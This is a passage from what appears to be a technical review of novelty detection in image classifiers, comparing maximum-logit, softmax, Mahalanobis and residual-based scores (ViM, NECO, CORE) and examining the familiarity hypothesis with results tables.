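The textures had high logits for all classes, so their maximum logits made them look familiar. The maximum logit had an AUROC of only 0.719 on them, compared with 0.858 for the maximum softmax probability and 0.857 for LogitGap. The overall logit level, which softmax discards, was misleading here.

LogitGap is similar to an earlier method. It equals K/(K − 1) times the difference between the largest logit and the average of all K logits, so it ranks images as softmax does at a very high temperature, which ODIN already used. It also ignores the overall level of the logits. For the two logit vectors with the same top probability of 0.70, LogitGap gives 1.540 and 1.543, so it barely separates the images that Liang and colleagues use to criticise softmax. They also present a theorem that LogitGap accepts no more novel images than softmax does at temperatures above 2(K − 1). For 1,000 classes,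 that threshold is 1,998, and above it the two rankings are almost identical anyway.

A second version, which departs further from softmax, averages only over the N highest logits, because the logits of the least likely classes are similar for known and novel images and mostly add noise. Liang and colleagues set N to 20% of the classes on large datasets. Alternatively, they choose N using 100 known images and artificial novel ones, which they make by blending the features of two known images and sometimes adding noise.

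The table shows average AUROCs with FPR95 in brackets. The CLIP row covers three sets of novel classes, while the other rows mix near-OOD and far-OOD data.

| Network and known data | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | LogitGap | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 0.772 (79%) | 0.770 (77%) | 0.792 (75%) | – |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 0.898 (37%) | 0.899 (48%) | 0.906 (35%) | 0.879 (38%) |
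| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 0.786 (57%) | 0.801 (56%) | 0.803 (55%) | 0.658 (76%) |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.846 (49%) | 0.843 (50%) | 0.847 (48%) | – |

LogitGap has the best average in every row, though sometimes by very little. In the CIFAR-10 row, AUROC and FPR95 rank the scores differently. The maximum logit has almost the same AUROC as the maximum softmax probability but a much higher FPR95. The Mahalanobis score has a lower AUROC than the maximum logit but a better FPR95. On CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis score is far behind on both measures.

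For the ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, LogitGap's small lead came from the easier tests. On the hard ImageNet set of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, it scored 0.725, the same as the maximum logit and slightly below the maximum softmax probability, which scored 0.732.

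## The familiarity hypothesis and the experiments behind it

Dietterich had written that the maximum logit should not work, so its success with novel classes needed an explanation. In 2022 Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis, which is that logit scores detect "the absence of familiar learned features rather than the presence of novelty". A familiar feature is one that normally responds to objects of the known classes, as a wheel feature might in a network trained on vehicles. If the hypothesis is right, a photograph of a porcupine gets a low maximum logit from such a network because it activates few of the features that any vehicle class relies on, and no feature has to respond to the quills.

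An outlier detector can catch a novel image only if the image's feature vector lies somewhere unusual. If the network had features that responded to unfamiliar content, novel images would produce strange activations and lie far out in feature space. If novel images merely fail to activate familiar features, most activations are weak and the feature vector lies near the centre of the space, among the known classes. Dietterich and Guyer gathered evidence for the second explanation, then tested three predictions that follow from it.

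### Short feature vectors near the centre

Vaze and colleagues had chosen the maximum logit partly because work going back to 2018 found that novel images have feature vectors with a smaller length, or norm, than known ones. Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that out-of-distribution images concentrate around a single centre in a trained network's feature space. Their detector measures an image's distance from that centre and treats closer images as novel, whereas outlier detectors usually treat more distant ones as novel.

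Dietterich and Guyer also counted active features. On CIFAR-10, known images had an average of about 10 features with activations above 1, while novel images had about 6. They later repeated the count on CIFAR-100 with thresholds from 0 to 5, and novel images again activated fewer features.

The effect also occurs in networks trained without class labels. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) reports results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 with two self-supervised methods, SimCLR and SimSiam. Feature vectors were slightly shorter for CIFAR-10 test images than for training images, and much shorter for CIFAR-100 images. Swapping the two datasets gave the same pattern. Weak activations therefore seem to be a general response to images unlike the training data, rather than a peculiarity of softmax classifiers.

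However, images that aren't novel can also produce short vectors. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018), networks learned to output a vector pointing in the same direction as a word vector for the correct label. Their outputs were significantly shorter for known images they misclassified than for those they classified correctly, so a short vector may only mean that the image is hard to classify.

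A long vector doesn't guarantee familiarity either. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) notes that unrecognisable fooling images and adversarial attacks can also activate a network's features strongly. According to *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), known images also switch certain neurons off, which length alone doesn't capture. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) cites networks in which the pattern reverses and novel images have the longer vectors.

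### Blurring the object

Low average activation doesn't show which features lower the logit. The missing features could be ones that respond to the object or to its usual background. The novel object could also activate features that count against the predicted class. To distinguish these possibilities, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have marked the objects.

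They blurred the object in each image, left the rest alone, and measured how each feature's activation changed. If blurring lowers a feature's activation, the feature responds to the object's presence. If blurring raises it, the feature is more active when the object is absent. They then combined the direction of this change with the sign of the feature's weight in the class logit, which gives four types:

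| Type | Activation when the object is blurred | Weight in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Falls | Positive |
| Positive absence | Rises | Positive |
| Negative presence | Falls | Negative |
| Negative absence | Rises | Negative |

For a bus, a feature that responds to a row of windows would probably count as positive presence. A feature that responds to open road and becomes more active when the bus disappears could count as positive absence.

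In Dietterich and Guyer's network, each feature's weights sum to almost exactly zero over the classes, because the weights started near zero and weight decay kept pulling them back. A positive weight therefore raises a class's logit relative to the other classes, and a negative weight lowers it.

A logit is a sum with one term, w_jk z_j, for each feature j. If a novel image's logit for class k is lower than the logit of known images, the shortfall is also a sum over features:

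shortfall = Σ_j w_jk (z_j, known − z_j, novel)

Adding up the terms for each feature type shows how much of the shortfall comes from that type. For the most novel-looking image, the positive-presence features contributed 6.232, and the other three types contributed 1.114, 0.050 and 0.130. About 83% of the total therefore came from features that normally respond to the object and support the predicted class.

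Part of the hypothesis is true by arithmetic, because a logit can fall only if features with positive weights become less active or features with negative weights become more active. The experiment could still have contradicted the hypothesis by showing that novel objects lowered the logit mainly by activating features with negative weights, or that the decrease came mainly from the background.

Dietterich and Guyer decomposed the scores of all 857 novel images. They report that the accuracy of telling known from novel images closely follows the size of the positive-presence contribution. Some of that agreement is by construction, because this contribution makes up much of the detection score. They conclude that better detection requires more specific features, which respond to known objects but not to novel ones.

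The experiment has two further weaknesses. A blurred patch is itself unlike anything in an ordinary photograph, so a feature may change because of the blur rather than because the object is gone. The detector under study was also rather poor, with an AUROC of 0.671 for known against novel objects. The decomposition explains the behaviour of a maximum logit that ranked a third of the pairs wrongly. (Blurring also makes known objects look novel, a weakness that the next section takes up.)

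### The test against the Mahalanobis score

The first prediction was that the maximum logit would detect novel classes better than the Mahalanobis score. Dietterich and Guyer compared both, along with the maximum softmax probability and DICE, on five sets of known and novel classes. For the CIFAR datasets they used a 100-layer DenseNet, a convolutional network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier ones. For the others they used a ResNet34, as Garrepalli had. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The last two rows use the easy and hard novel classes of Vaze and colleagues.

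| Data | Known / novel classes | Maximum logit | Maximum softmax | DICE | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.868 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 / 10 | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.738 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette | 6 / 4 | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.771 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easy | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.815 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, hard | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.733 | 0.515 |

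The first three rows are averages over five random splits of the classes, with standard deviations between 0.02 and 0.07. Each ImageNet row comes from a single run. In every row the Mahalanobis score trails the maximum logit by at least 0.18, far more than chance could explain.

The DICE column contains some evidence that Dietterich and Guyer don't discuss. DICE ranks the weights by their average contribution to the logits, keeps the most positive 10% and sets the rest to zero, including every negative weight. It then applies the log-sum-exp to the resulting logits. Compared with the maximum logit, its AUROC was 0.043 lower on ImageNette, very slightly higher on the hard ImageNet classes, and less than 0.02 lower elsewhere. These results fit the PASCAL decomposition well, since DICE should have done much worse if novel objects were detected mainly through features that count against the predicted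 class.

Dietterich and Guyer attribute the Mahalanobis score's failure to how it weights features. The maximum logit has separate weights for each class, so it depends only on the features that the classifier learned to use for that class. The Mahalanobis score uses one covariance matrix for all classes, so a feature's weight depends on how much it varies over the whole training set and how it varies with other features. A feature that matters for recognising trucks counts just as much when the nearest class is "cat".

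That is right about the metric, but the Mahalanobis score does contain a class-specific part. Expanding the square gives

M²(z) = zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z − 2 · max over k of g_k(z), where g_k(z) = μ_kᵀ Σ⁻¹ z − ½ μ_kᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_k

Each g_k is a class-specific weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and is the logit of class k in linear discriminant analysis. The Mahalanobis score is thus a length term, the same for all classes, minus twice the maximum logit. If novel images have short feature vectors, their low maximum logit makes them look novel, but their small length term makes them look familiar.

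An invented example shows how the length term can win. Suppose there are 384 uncorrelated features with variance 1, and consider one known class whose mean lies 5 units from the centre of the space. Novel images scatter around the centre with variance 0.9, slightly less than known images because they activate fewer features. The averages are:

| | Length term | g_k | M² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known images | 409 | 12.5 | 384 |
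| Novel images | 345.6 | −12.5 | 370.6 |

The values of g_k spread by only about 5 around these averages, so g_k alone separates the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.999. But the full Mahalanobis score gives the novel images *lower* novelty on average, and its AUROC is about 0.36. The class direction contributes a clear signal, but a small difference in spread across the other 383 directions outweighs it.

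Real features are correlated and real novel images don't sit exactly at the centre, so the numbers are only illustrative. But a related effect occurs in trained networks. When *Mahalanobis++* (2025) shrank the feature vectors of out-of-distribution images to about half their length, all of them were classified as known using the Mahalanobis score.

The five results are evidence against one particular distance, on the features of particular networks. Even on similar data, that distance can score far higher than 0.597. In Liang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests it came close to the maximum logit, although their novel images came from other datasets. The decomposition explains why a logit falls when a novel object appears, but some other function of the same features could still detect the object better. Garrepalli's oracle, which learned from labelled examples, had already done so by a wide margin.

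### Training on eighty extra classes

If a network recognizes novel objects by the absence of familiar features, it should do so better when its features are more specific, because novel objects would activate fewer of them by accident. Dietterich and Guyer predicted that training on additional labelled classes, which they call auxiliary classes, would produce more specific features.

They tested this on CIFAR-100 by picking 10 classes at random as known and 10 as novel. They trained one DenseNet on only the 10 known classes and another, with the ordinary softmax loss, on those 10 plus the remaining 80 as auxiliary classes. To detect novelty, they used the largest logit among the 10 known classes. Over five random choices of classes, adding the auxiliary classes raised the average AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. With the Mahalanobis score, it rose from 0.540 to only 0.588.

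Dietterich and Guyer also examined whether the features had become more specialised. They counted a feature as active on an image if its activation was in the top 40% of all activations on known test images. With ordinary training, most of the 384 features were active on 30% to 50% of these images, and none on fewer than 20% or more than 65%. With auxiliary classes, the range was much wider. Many features were active on few images, including five that were active on at most 2%. The hypothesis predicts this, but 20 other features were less specialised and were active on at least 70% of the images. They have no explanation for those 20.

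The novel images still had weaker activations after auxiliary training. Dietterich and Guyer therefore find it unsurprising that distances in feature space remained poor.

The gain is large, but its cause is less certain than the experiment suggests. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so the second network learned from 45,000 images and the first from 5,000. More images would probably improve the features even without more classes. The auxiliary classes also give the network examples from outside the known classes. CIFAR-100 consists of 20 groups of related classes, such as five kinds of tree. If maples are novel, oaks are probably among the auxiliary classes, and the network has already learned to give oaks low logits for the 10 known classes, which would directly help it detect maples as novel.

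Dietterich and Guyer note that auxiliary training resembles Outlier Exposure in this respect. Auxiliary training might share that method's weakness when the auxiliary classes come from a different domain than the novel ones, and the CIFAR-100 experiment can't rule this out.

### How strong a claim?

Dietterich and Guyer compare their networks to the kittens in an experiment by Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper. From the age of two weeks to five months, each kitten saw only vertical lines or only horizontal ones. Afterwards the kittens were nearly blind to lines in the other direction. A kitten raised with vertical lines would play with a rod held upright but ignore it when it was held flat. Dietterich and Guyer suggest that networks, too, may detect only the kinds of variation present in their training data.

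Taken literally, this conflicts with the success of Garrepalli's oracle. More plausibly, the features respond to what is new about novel objects, but only weakly.

The hypothesis also suggests why several more elaborate detectors work. ARPL+CS moves the feature vectors of known images away from the centre and trains against generated images placed there. Dietterich and Guyer interpret this as strengthening familiarity, because novel images will land in the centre. ODIN makes a small change to the image that is supposed to raise the top softmax probability more for known images than for novel ones, but Dietterich and Guyer did not observe this in their experiments. They think ODIN still measures familiarity, since it only slightly modifies the maximum softmax probability.

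Dietterich and Guyer argue that combining several networks to measure uncertainty will help little unless the networks rely on different features. Vaze and colleagues' ensemble fits this argument, since combining five networks raised the AUROC on TinyImageNet by only 0.01.

### Colour, shape and more varied features

Xu, Keuper and Kao (2024), in *Know Yourself Better*, tested the closely related idea that a network detects novel classes better when it has learned more kinds of features of the known objects. They present their work as complementary to the familiarity hypothesis. Their first experiment used small artificial images in which they could control what a network had to learn.

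One network learned to tell blue circles from red rectangles. Colour alone is enough for this task, and convolutional networks tend to rely more on colour than on shape. A second network also had to recognise red circles, so it needed both colour and shape. Both networks were then tested on blue rectangles as the novel objects, which colour alone can't distinguish from blue circles.

To check what the networks had learned, Xu and colleagues froze their early layers and retrained the rest on unfilled outlines, where colour was no help. With everything frozen up to the last hidden layer, the first network told circles from rectangles 62% of the time and the second 72%. The second network had learned more about shape, and the first had still picked up a little that it didn't need. The AUROCs for blue rectangles were:

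| Score | Two known classes | Three known classes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| Length of the feature vector | 0.811 | 0.970 |
| Mahalanobis score | 0.897 | 0.915 |

The large gain in the length score is the clearest result. The test had only 50 novel images, so the small gains in the other two scores could be due to chance. The Mahalanobis score still performed worse than the softmax score in both networks. Xu and colleagues suspect that softmax and vector length are less affected by noise and redundancy in the features.

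The training images include both blue shapes and rectangles, so a blue rectangle is novel only in its combination of color and shape. The familiarity hypothesis can still explain its detection. A blue rectangle lacks the roundness that supports the "blue circle" logit and the redness that supports the "red rectangle" logit, so it doesn't have all the familiar features of either class. This explanation holds only if the network has learned both color and shape.

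Their second experiment used CIFAR-100 and is closer to auxiliary training. They divided the 100 classes into five groups, each with one class from every set of related classes, and always held out the fifth group as novel. They trained networks on one, two, three or all four of the remaining groups. Detection of the novel classes improved with each added group, while accuracy on the known classes stayed about the same. The features also separated the novel classes from one another better. As in Dietterich and Guyer's experiment, adding classes also added training images, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

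Xu and colleagues then built the kind of ensemble Dietterich and Guyer had called for. They used supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes other images apart. A temperature setting determines how strongly training concentrates on the most similar pairs from different classes. Networks trained at different temperatures agreed less often about novel images than networks trained at the same temperature, which suggests that changing the temperature led them to learn different features. To detect novel images, Xu and colleagues added up the lengths of the networks' feature vectors.

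On TinyImageNet, the best single network reached an AUROC of 0.785 and the best pair reached 0.814. The gain is larger than Vaze and colleagues got from five similar networks, but it started from a lower score. The pair also scored below the 0.830 that Vaze and colleagues got from one well-trained classifier with the maximum logit. Xu and colleagues omit that result from their comparison and list the old undertrained baseline instead.

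### A distance that beats the largest logit

Dietterich and Guyer speculated that the maximum logit would keep working well even where features represent novel objects well. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested this on stronger networks, a ResNet50 and two much larger recent ones, ConvNeXtV2-H and Hiera-H, which had been trained only on the standard ImageNet images. Exposure to the novel classes in a larger pretraining dataset therefore can't explain the results, as it might for some other large networks.

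One of their scores does not use the logits. It averages the feature vectors of the correctly classified training images in each class, then compares a new image's feature vector with these averages by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The class with the highest similarity becomes the predicted label, and if that similarity is low, the object may be novel.

They measured success by the area under the open-set classification rate curve, a measure that also requires the system to label known images correctly. The table gives the results for NINCO, a collection of novel images that its makers checked for ImageNet classes.

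| Network | Maximum logit | Maximum softmax | Cosine similarity to class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.625 | 0.664 | 0.681 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.773 |
| Hiera-H | 0.706 | 0.760 | 0.809 |

The class means also beat both logit scores on the three other sets of novel images, with all three networks. Some of their lead over the maximum logit may come from rejecting mislabelled known images, which this measure rewards. Softmax is good at that too, so the lead over softmax is stronger evidence that the class means are better at detecting novel objects.

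The ResNet50 result is the hardest to reconcile with a general claim that distances work poorly. ResNet50 belongs to the same family as Dietterich and Guyer's ResNet34 and is not much larger. They found the Mahalanobis score close to useless on the hard ImageNet classes, yet a simpler comparison with class means does well here. The two results aren't directly comparable because the novel images and the measure differ, but they suggest that the choice of distance matters as much as the size of the network.

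The result also weakens the argument that a good score must weigh features class by class. Rabinowitz and colleagues tried the same cosine comparison after multiplying each feature by its weight in the class's logit. On NINCO, this lowered the ResNet50's result from 0.681 to 0.365 and barely changed the results of the two larger networks, which went from 0.773 to 0.772 and from 0.809 to 0.807.

Cosine similarity avoids the conflict inside the Mahalanobis score because it ignores length. If z and the class mean μ_k are both rescaled to length 1, the squared distance between them is

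‖z − μ_k‖² = 2 − 2 cos(z, μ_k)

The length term is now constant, leaving a logit with the class mean as its weight vector. This score is designed to detect outliers, but it also measures familiarity, because an image scores well when it has the pattern of features typical of a known class. The familiarity hypothesis could therefore be right about what these scores detect even where a distance score outperforms the maximum logit.

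## What logit scores miss, and scores that add the missing part

We would expect a score that measures familiar features to wrongly reject a known object whose features are hidden. We would also expect it to wrongly accept a novel object when familiar features are present, either because a known object is in the same picture or because the novel object looks like a known one.

### Hidden objects and mixed scenes

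Dietterich and Guyer blurred out the known objects in their PASCAL photographs, which cut the maximum logit's AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540. When a known image was paired with a novel one after the blurring, the score ranked the known image as more novel 46% of the time.

Blurring is only a rough substitute for occlusion because it affects the whole object, whereas a branch in front of a bird usually leaves part of the bird visible and adds features of its own. Flagging a completely hidden object isn't necessarily a mistake, since nobody could name the object from the picture. It does little harm if a person checks the flagged images, but a biologist searching for new species would waste time on bad photographs of common ones.

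Images that contain both known and novel objects cause the opposite error. Suppose a moth trap photographs a common species next to an undescribed one. The common moth activates its usual features and keeps its class's logit high, so the image is accepted as known. The novel object at (4, 0, 3) in the first section's toy network is missed for the same reason.

The PASCAL experiment can't show how often this happens, because Dietterich and Guyer removed all images with several objects. Cropping each object and scoring it separately would help, but only if the object detector also finds novel objects.

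People can also mislead these scores by deliberately altering images to suppress familiar features or add them.

### Novel species that resemble known ones

A novel object that shares most of its features with a known class should produce a high logit for that class. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues call this the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (2024), where they measured how its strength depends on the biological relationship between novel and known species.

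Their images came from iNat2021, a collection of about 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species. They trained one set of networks on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species. They then grouped the remaining species by "hops", the number of levels up the biological classification to the first group that also contains a known species. A novel species one hop away shares a genus with a known one, at two hops only a family, and at three only an order. The other birds or insects are four hops away, and plants and fungi are seven. All the networks were ResNet50s trained from scratch, so pretraining could not have exposed them to the novel species.

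At one hop, the maximum logit of a single network had an AUROC of 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects. The networks labelled 67% of known birds and 83% of known insects correctly. Lang and colleagues also compared three scores using groups of five networks. One was the maximum logit. Another measured how much the five networks' predictions disagreed. The third was an outlier detector, the distance to the nearest training image after rescaling all feature vectors to length 1. These are the AUROCs for novel species one hop away:

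| Score, five networks | Birds | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.701 | 0.780 |
| Disagreement | 0.670 | 0.746 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.641 | 0.726 |

Detection generally improved with distance, and the maximum logit performed best up to six hops. But plants and fungi were harder to detect than animals six hops away, and disagreement detected them better than the maximum logit did. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants look familiar because they often appear in the background of bird and insect photographs. Nearest-neighbour distance performed worst at both extremes, so measuring distance in feature space doesn't solve the problem of look-alikes.

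Changing the features helped more. Lang and colleagues added output layers that predict an image's genus, family and higher groups, then reversed the training signal from these layers to the encoder. The encoder therefore learned features that identify the species but make its wider group harder to predict. At one hop, this raised the maximum logit's AUROC from 0.701 to 0.727 for birds and from 0.780 to 0.795 for insects. The nearest-neighbour distance improved more, from 0.641 to 0.678 for birds and from 0.726 to 0.764 for insects.

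Accuracy on the known species hardly changed, so better classification can't explain the gain. The result fits Dietterich and Guyer's view that better detection requires more specific features. However, the method made distant species harder to detect, and even the improved score put more than a quarter of the bird pairs in the wrong order.

### The part of the features that no logit uses

The moth trap's problem may be easier to solve than the problem of the look-alikes. In the toy network, the third feature of the image (4, 0, 3) is an obvious sign of novelty, but the logits don't depend on that feature.

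Any feature vector can be split into two parts at right angles to each other:

z = z_W + z_⊥, with w_k·z_⊥ = 0 for every class k

The first part, z_W, is a weighted sum of the class weight vectors. The second part, z_⊥, is orthogonal to all of them. Each logit is therefore

ℓ_k = w_k·z = w_k·z_W

and z_⊥ drops out. Changing it has no effect on the maximum logit, the softmax probabilities, the energy score or LogitGap, since all of these are computed from the logits. The toy network's weight vectors are (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), so (4, 0, 3) splits into z_W = (2, −2, 0) and z_⊥ = (2, 2, 3). An ordinary known object at (4, 0, 0) has the same z_W, and its z_⊥ is (2, 2, 0).

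Whether a network has such an orthogonal part depends on how many features and classes it has. With d features and K classes, the K weight vectors span at most K dimensions, which leaves at least d − K dimensions for z_⊥. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100 has 512 features and 100 classes, so at least 412 dimensions don't affect the logits. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, which leaves at least 1,048 such dimensions.

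Many vision transformers have fewer features than classes. The common ViT-B/16 has 768 features, and the 1,000 ImageNet weight vectors can span all 768 dimensions. If they do, z_⊥ is always zero, and one could reconstruct the feature vector from the logits. The maximum logit still discards most of the information because it reduces 1,000 numbers to one, but another function of the logits could use it.

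The classification loss doesn't change if z_⊥ changes, so it neither rewards nor penalises anything the encoder puts there. That could allow information about novelty to survive, but it doesn't guarantee that any exists. An earlier score called NuSA, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, describe, tests this fairly directly. It measures the share of a feature vector's length that affects the logits:

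NuSA(z) = ‖z_W‖ / ‖z‖

A low NuSA score suggests novelty. *NECO* (Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues, 2023) compared NuSA with the maximum logit on a ResNet18. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, NuSA scored 0.884 on house numbers, against 0.772 for the maximum logit, but only 0.703 on CIFAR-10 photographs, against 0.754. With a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, NuSA averaged 0.592 over five novel datasets, against 0.695 for the maximum logit. The orthogonal part can therefore reveal some kinds of novelty, but it's an unreliable detector by itself.

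### Three scores that combine the parts

ViM, NECO and CORE add information from the features to a logit score. None uses exactly the split into z_W and z_⊥, which affects how to interpret their results.

ViM looks at where the training data lie instead of at the class weights. It applies principal component analysis to the feature vectors of 200,000 training images and keeps the D directions in which they are largest. (If the logits include constant terms, it first shifts the origin to absorb them.) The part of a new feature vector outside these directions is the residual r. ViM treats the residual's length as the logit of an extra class, much as OpenMax added a class for "unknown", and uses that class's softmax probability as the novelty score. This ranks images in the same order as

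ViM(z) = α‖r‖ − LSE(z)

where LSE is the log-sum-exp of the ordinary logits. The constant α scales the residual so that its average on training images equals the average maximum logit. Wang and colleagues set D to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and usually to 512 for smaller ones. When there are fewer features than classes, they suggest keeping between one and two thirds of the directions.

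In the toy network, with D = 2, the residual is the third feature, which has an average size of about 0.16 in training. The average maximum logit is about 4, so α is about 25. An average known image scores about 0, while the novel object at (4, 0, 3) scores 25 × 3 − 4 = 71, so ViM detects it easily. But the known object with an odd background, at (4, 0, 1), also scores high, at 21. The other novel object, at (1, 1, 0), scores about −0.7, close to an average known image, although its maximum logit of 0 was low enough to identify it as novel. Real residuals combine many directions, so their length usually varies less among known images, but the background can still cause false alarms.

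NECO uses the same kind of principal directions but measures the share of the vector's length that lies within them:

NECO(z) = ‖Pz‖ / ‖z‖ = √(1 − ‖r‖² / ‖z‖²)

Here P projects the vector onto the chosen directions, and a low ratio suggests novelty. Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply the ratio by the maximum logit for transformers, and they also do this in their ResNet50 results.

Ben Ammar and colleagues justify the ratio by neural collapse, a pattern that appears when training continues long after a network fits its training labels. The feature vectors of each class gather around the class mean, and the means spread out at equal angles. They observed that the average feature vector of novel images also became nearly orthogonal to the class means. If so, the average novel vector has almost no length in the directions that known images occupy. They acknowledge that this need not hold for individual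 images. Two novel images could have feature vectors that extend far in opposite ways along those directions and cancel out in the average.

CORE, the most recent of the three, splits off only the direction of the predicted class. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, define the residual for predicted class c as

u = z − (w_c·z / ‖w_c‖²) w_c

From training images, they estimate the average direction m_c of this residual for each class. On ImageNet they used only about 13 images per class. CORE then adds a logit score to the cosine of the angle between the new image's residual and that average direction:

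CORE(z) = [LSE(z)] + [cos(u, m_c)]

The square brackets mean that CORE subtracts the quantity's mean over training images and divides by its standard deviation. A low total suggests that the image is novel. The cosine depends on the residual's direction, whereas ViM measures its length.

This residual is orthogonal only to the predicted class's weight vector, so in most networks it still affects the other classes' logits. Yang and colleagues describe it as information that the classifier discards and logit scores can't capture, which is wrong for those networks. Suppose the two class weight vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an image has z = (3, 2). The predicted class is the first, and the residual is (0, 2), which gives the second class its logit of 2. CORE may therefore get some of its signal from the pattern of the other classes' logits, which OpenMax already used.

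They also claim that adding the two standardised scores flags an image if either one is abnormal, but a high score can offset a low one. An image two standard deviations above average on one score and two below on the other gets a total of 0, the same as an average known image. Giving more weight to the lower score would match their description better, but it did slightly worse in their tests, with an average AUROC of 0.838 against 0.849 for the sum.

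### Do the gains come from the orthogonal part?

Each paper's results let us compare the logit score alone, the added part alone and the two combined. ViM and CORE use the log-sum-exp as the logit score, and NECO uses the maximum logit. BiT, RepVGG and the ResNets are convolutional networks, while ViT, Swin and DeiT are transformers. The known images come from ImageNet except where the table names CIFAR-100. The novel images differ between papers, so the AUROCs are comparable only within each row.

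| Method | Network | Logit score alone | Added part alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | BiT | 0.785 | 0.841 | 0.909 |
| ViM | RepVGG | 0.764 | 0.842 | 0.878 |
| ViM | ResNet50d | 0.711 | 0.870 | 0.892 |
| ViM | ViT | 0.949 | 0.929 | 0.962 |
| ViM | Swin | 0.878 | 0.929 | 0.941 |
| ViM | DeiT | 0.728 | 0.842 | 0.853 |
| NECO | ResNet50 | 0.695 | 0.719 | 0.789 |
| NECO | ViT | 0.930 | 0.915 | 0.941 |
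| NECO | Swin V2 | 0.768 | 0.783 | 0.806 |
| NECO | DeiT | 0.759 | 0.601 | 0.774 |
| CORE | ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.753 | 0.821 |
| CORE | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.772 | 0.763 | 0.808 |
| CORE | ResNet50 | 0.820 | 0.843 | 0.867 |
| CORE | ViT | 0.793 | 0.823 | 0.843 |
| CORE | Swin | 0.840 | 0.882 | 0.907 |

The combination beats both its parts in all 15 rows, and the added part alone beats the logit score in ten, so the features contain useful information that these simple logit scores leave out.

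NECO's reported performance is probably too high, because Ben Ammar and colleagues chose the number of principal directions separately for each novel test set, picking the value with the lowest FPR95. For the same ViT, they used 140 directions on one set and 490 on another. A user who doesn't know what novelty to expect can't choose the number this way. The effect may be small, though, because performance in their tests was fairly stable above a certain number.

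The gains may not come from the strictly orthogonal part. The ViT has fewer features than ImageNet has classes, so it may have no such part, yet all three methods improved on its logit score. On this network, the added scores may make better use of information that the logits also contain. In the ViM tests, the convolutional networks trained on ImageNet gained more on average, and those with more features than classes do have an orthogonal part. But the networks differ in too many other ways to attribute the larger gains to that part.

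ViM's results on separate datasets give better evidence that its residual matters. With BiT, the residual averaged 8.16 on close-ups of textures and 4.65 on iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals. Adding the residual raised AUROC from 0.811 to 0.989 on textures, but only from 0.845 to 0.893 on iNaturalist. Several simpler scores also did better than the residual alone on iNaturalist.

The Mahalanobis score already uses much of this information, because it gives extra weight to the low-variance directions that make up most of ViM's residual. In the ViM tests, the Mahalanobis score reached 0.866 on BiT, 0.043 below ViM, but was within 0.02 of ViM on the other five networks. It also beat NECO on the ResNet50, Swin V2 and DeiT networks in Ben Ammar and colleagues' tests.

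### Convolutional networks and transformers

CORE had the highest average AUROC of the 17 scores in its paper, and its lowest result on any of the five networks was 0.808. Other scores were much less consistent across networks. Yang and colleagues report that feature-based methods, including the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores, drop the most between convolutional networks and transformers.

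Their averages contradict this. Four of the five feature-based methods did better on the two transformers than on the three convolutional networks. On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis score rose from 0.636 with the ResNet50 to 0.772 with the ViT and 0.879 with the Swin. ASH, which sets the smaller activations to zero before computing the logits, dropped the most, from 0.837 with the ResNet50 to 0.368 with the ViT and 0.534 with the Swin.

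The k-nearest-neighbour distance scored much lower on the ViT (0.448) than on the ResNet50 (0.730), mostly because it had too few reference images. The main comparison gave each method only 1% of the ImageNet training images, or about 13 examples for most classes. With all the training images, the same detector scored 0.778 on the ViT and 0.795 on the ResNet50. Five networks are also too few to establish a general difference between the two architectures, and the next section covers a comparison of 44 models.

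### Look-alikes again

Most of the novel datasets in these papers differ from the known images in more than their classes, which makes the gains less relevant to open-set recognition. The hard ImageNet classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark are a better test, and on them adding the missing part often didn't help:

| Network | Maximum logit | ViM | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.707 | 0.631 | 0.676 |
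| ViT | 0.710 | 0.625 | 0.701 |
| Swin | 0.788 | 0.793 | 0.831 |

In Yang and colleagues' tests, CORE beat the maximum logit on textures with all three networks, but on the hard classes only with the Swin. With their CIFAR-100 networks, the maximum logit also detected CIFAR-10 objects better than CORE did, by about 0.02. Yang and colleagues attribute this weakness to residuals that point in the same direction when known and novel classes are very similar. NECO trailed the maximum logit by more on this pair of datasets, scoring 0.703 against 0.754 on a ResNet18, although it beat the maximum logit by 0.113 on house numbers.

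## Distance detectors on large pretrained models

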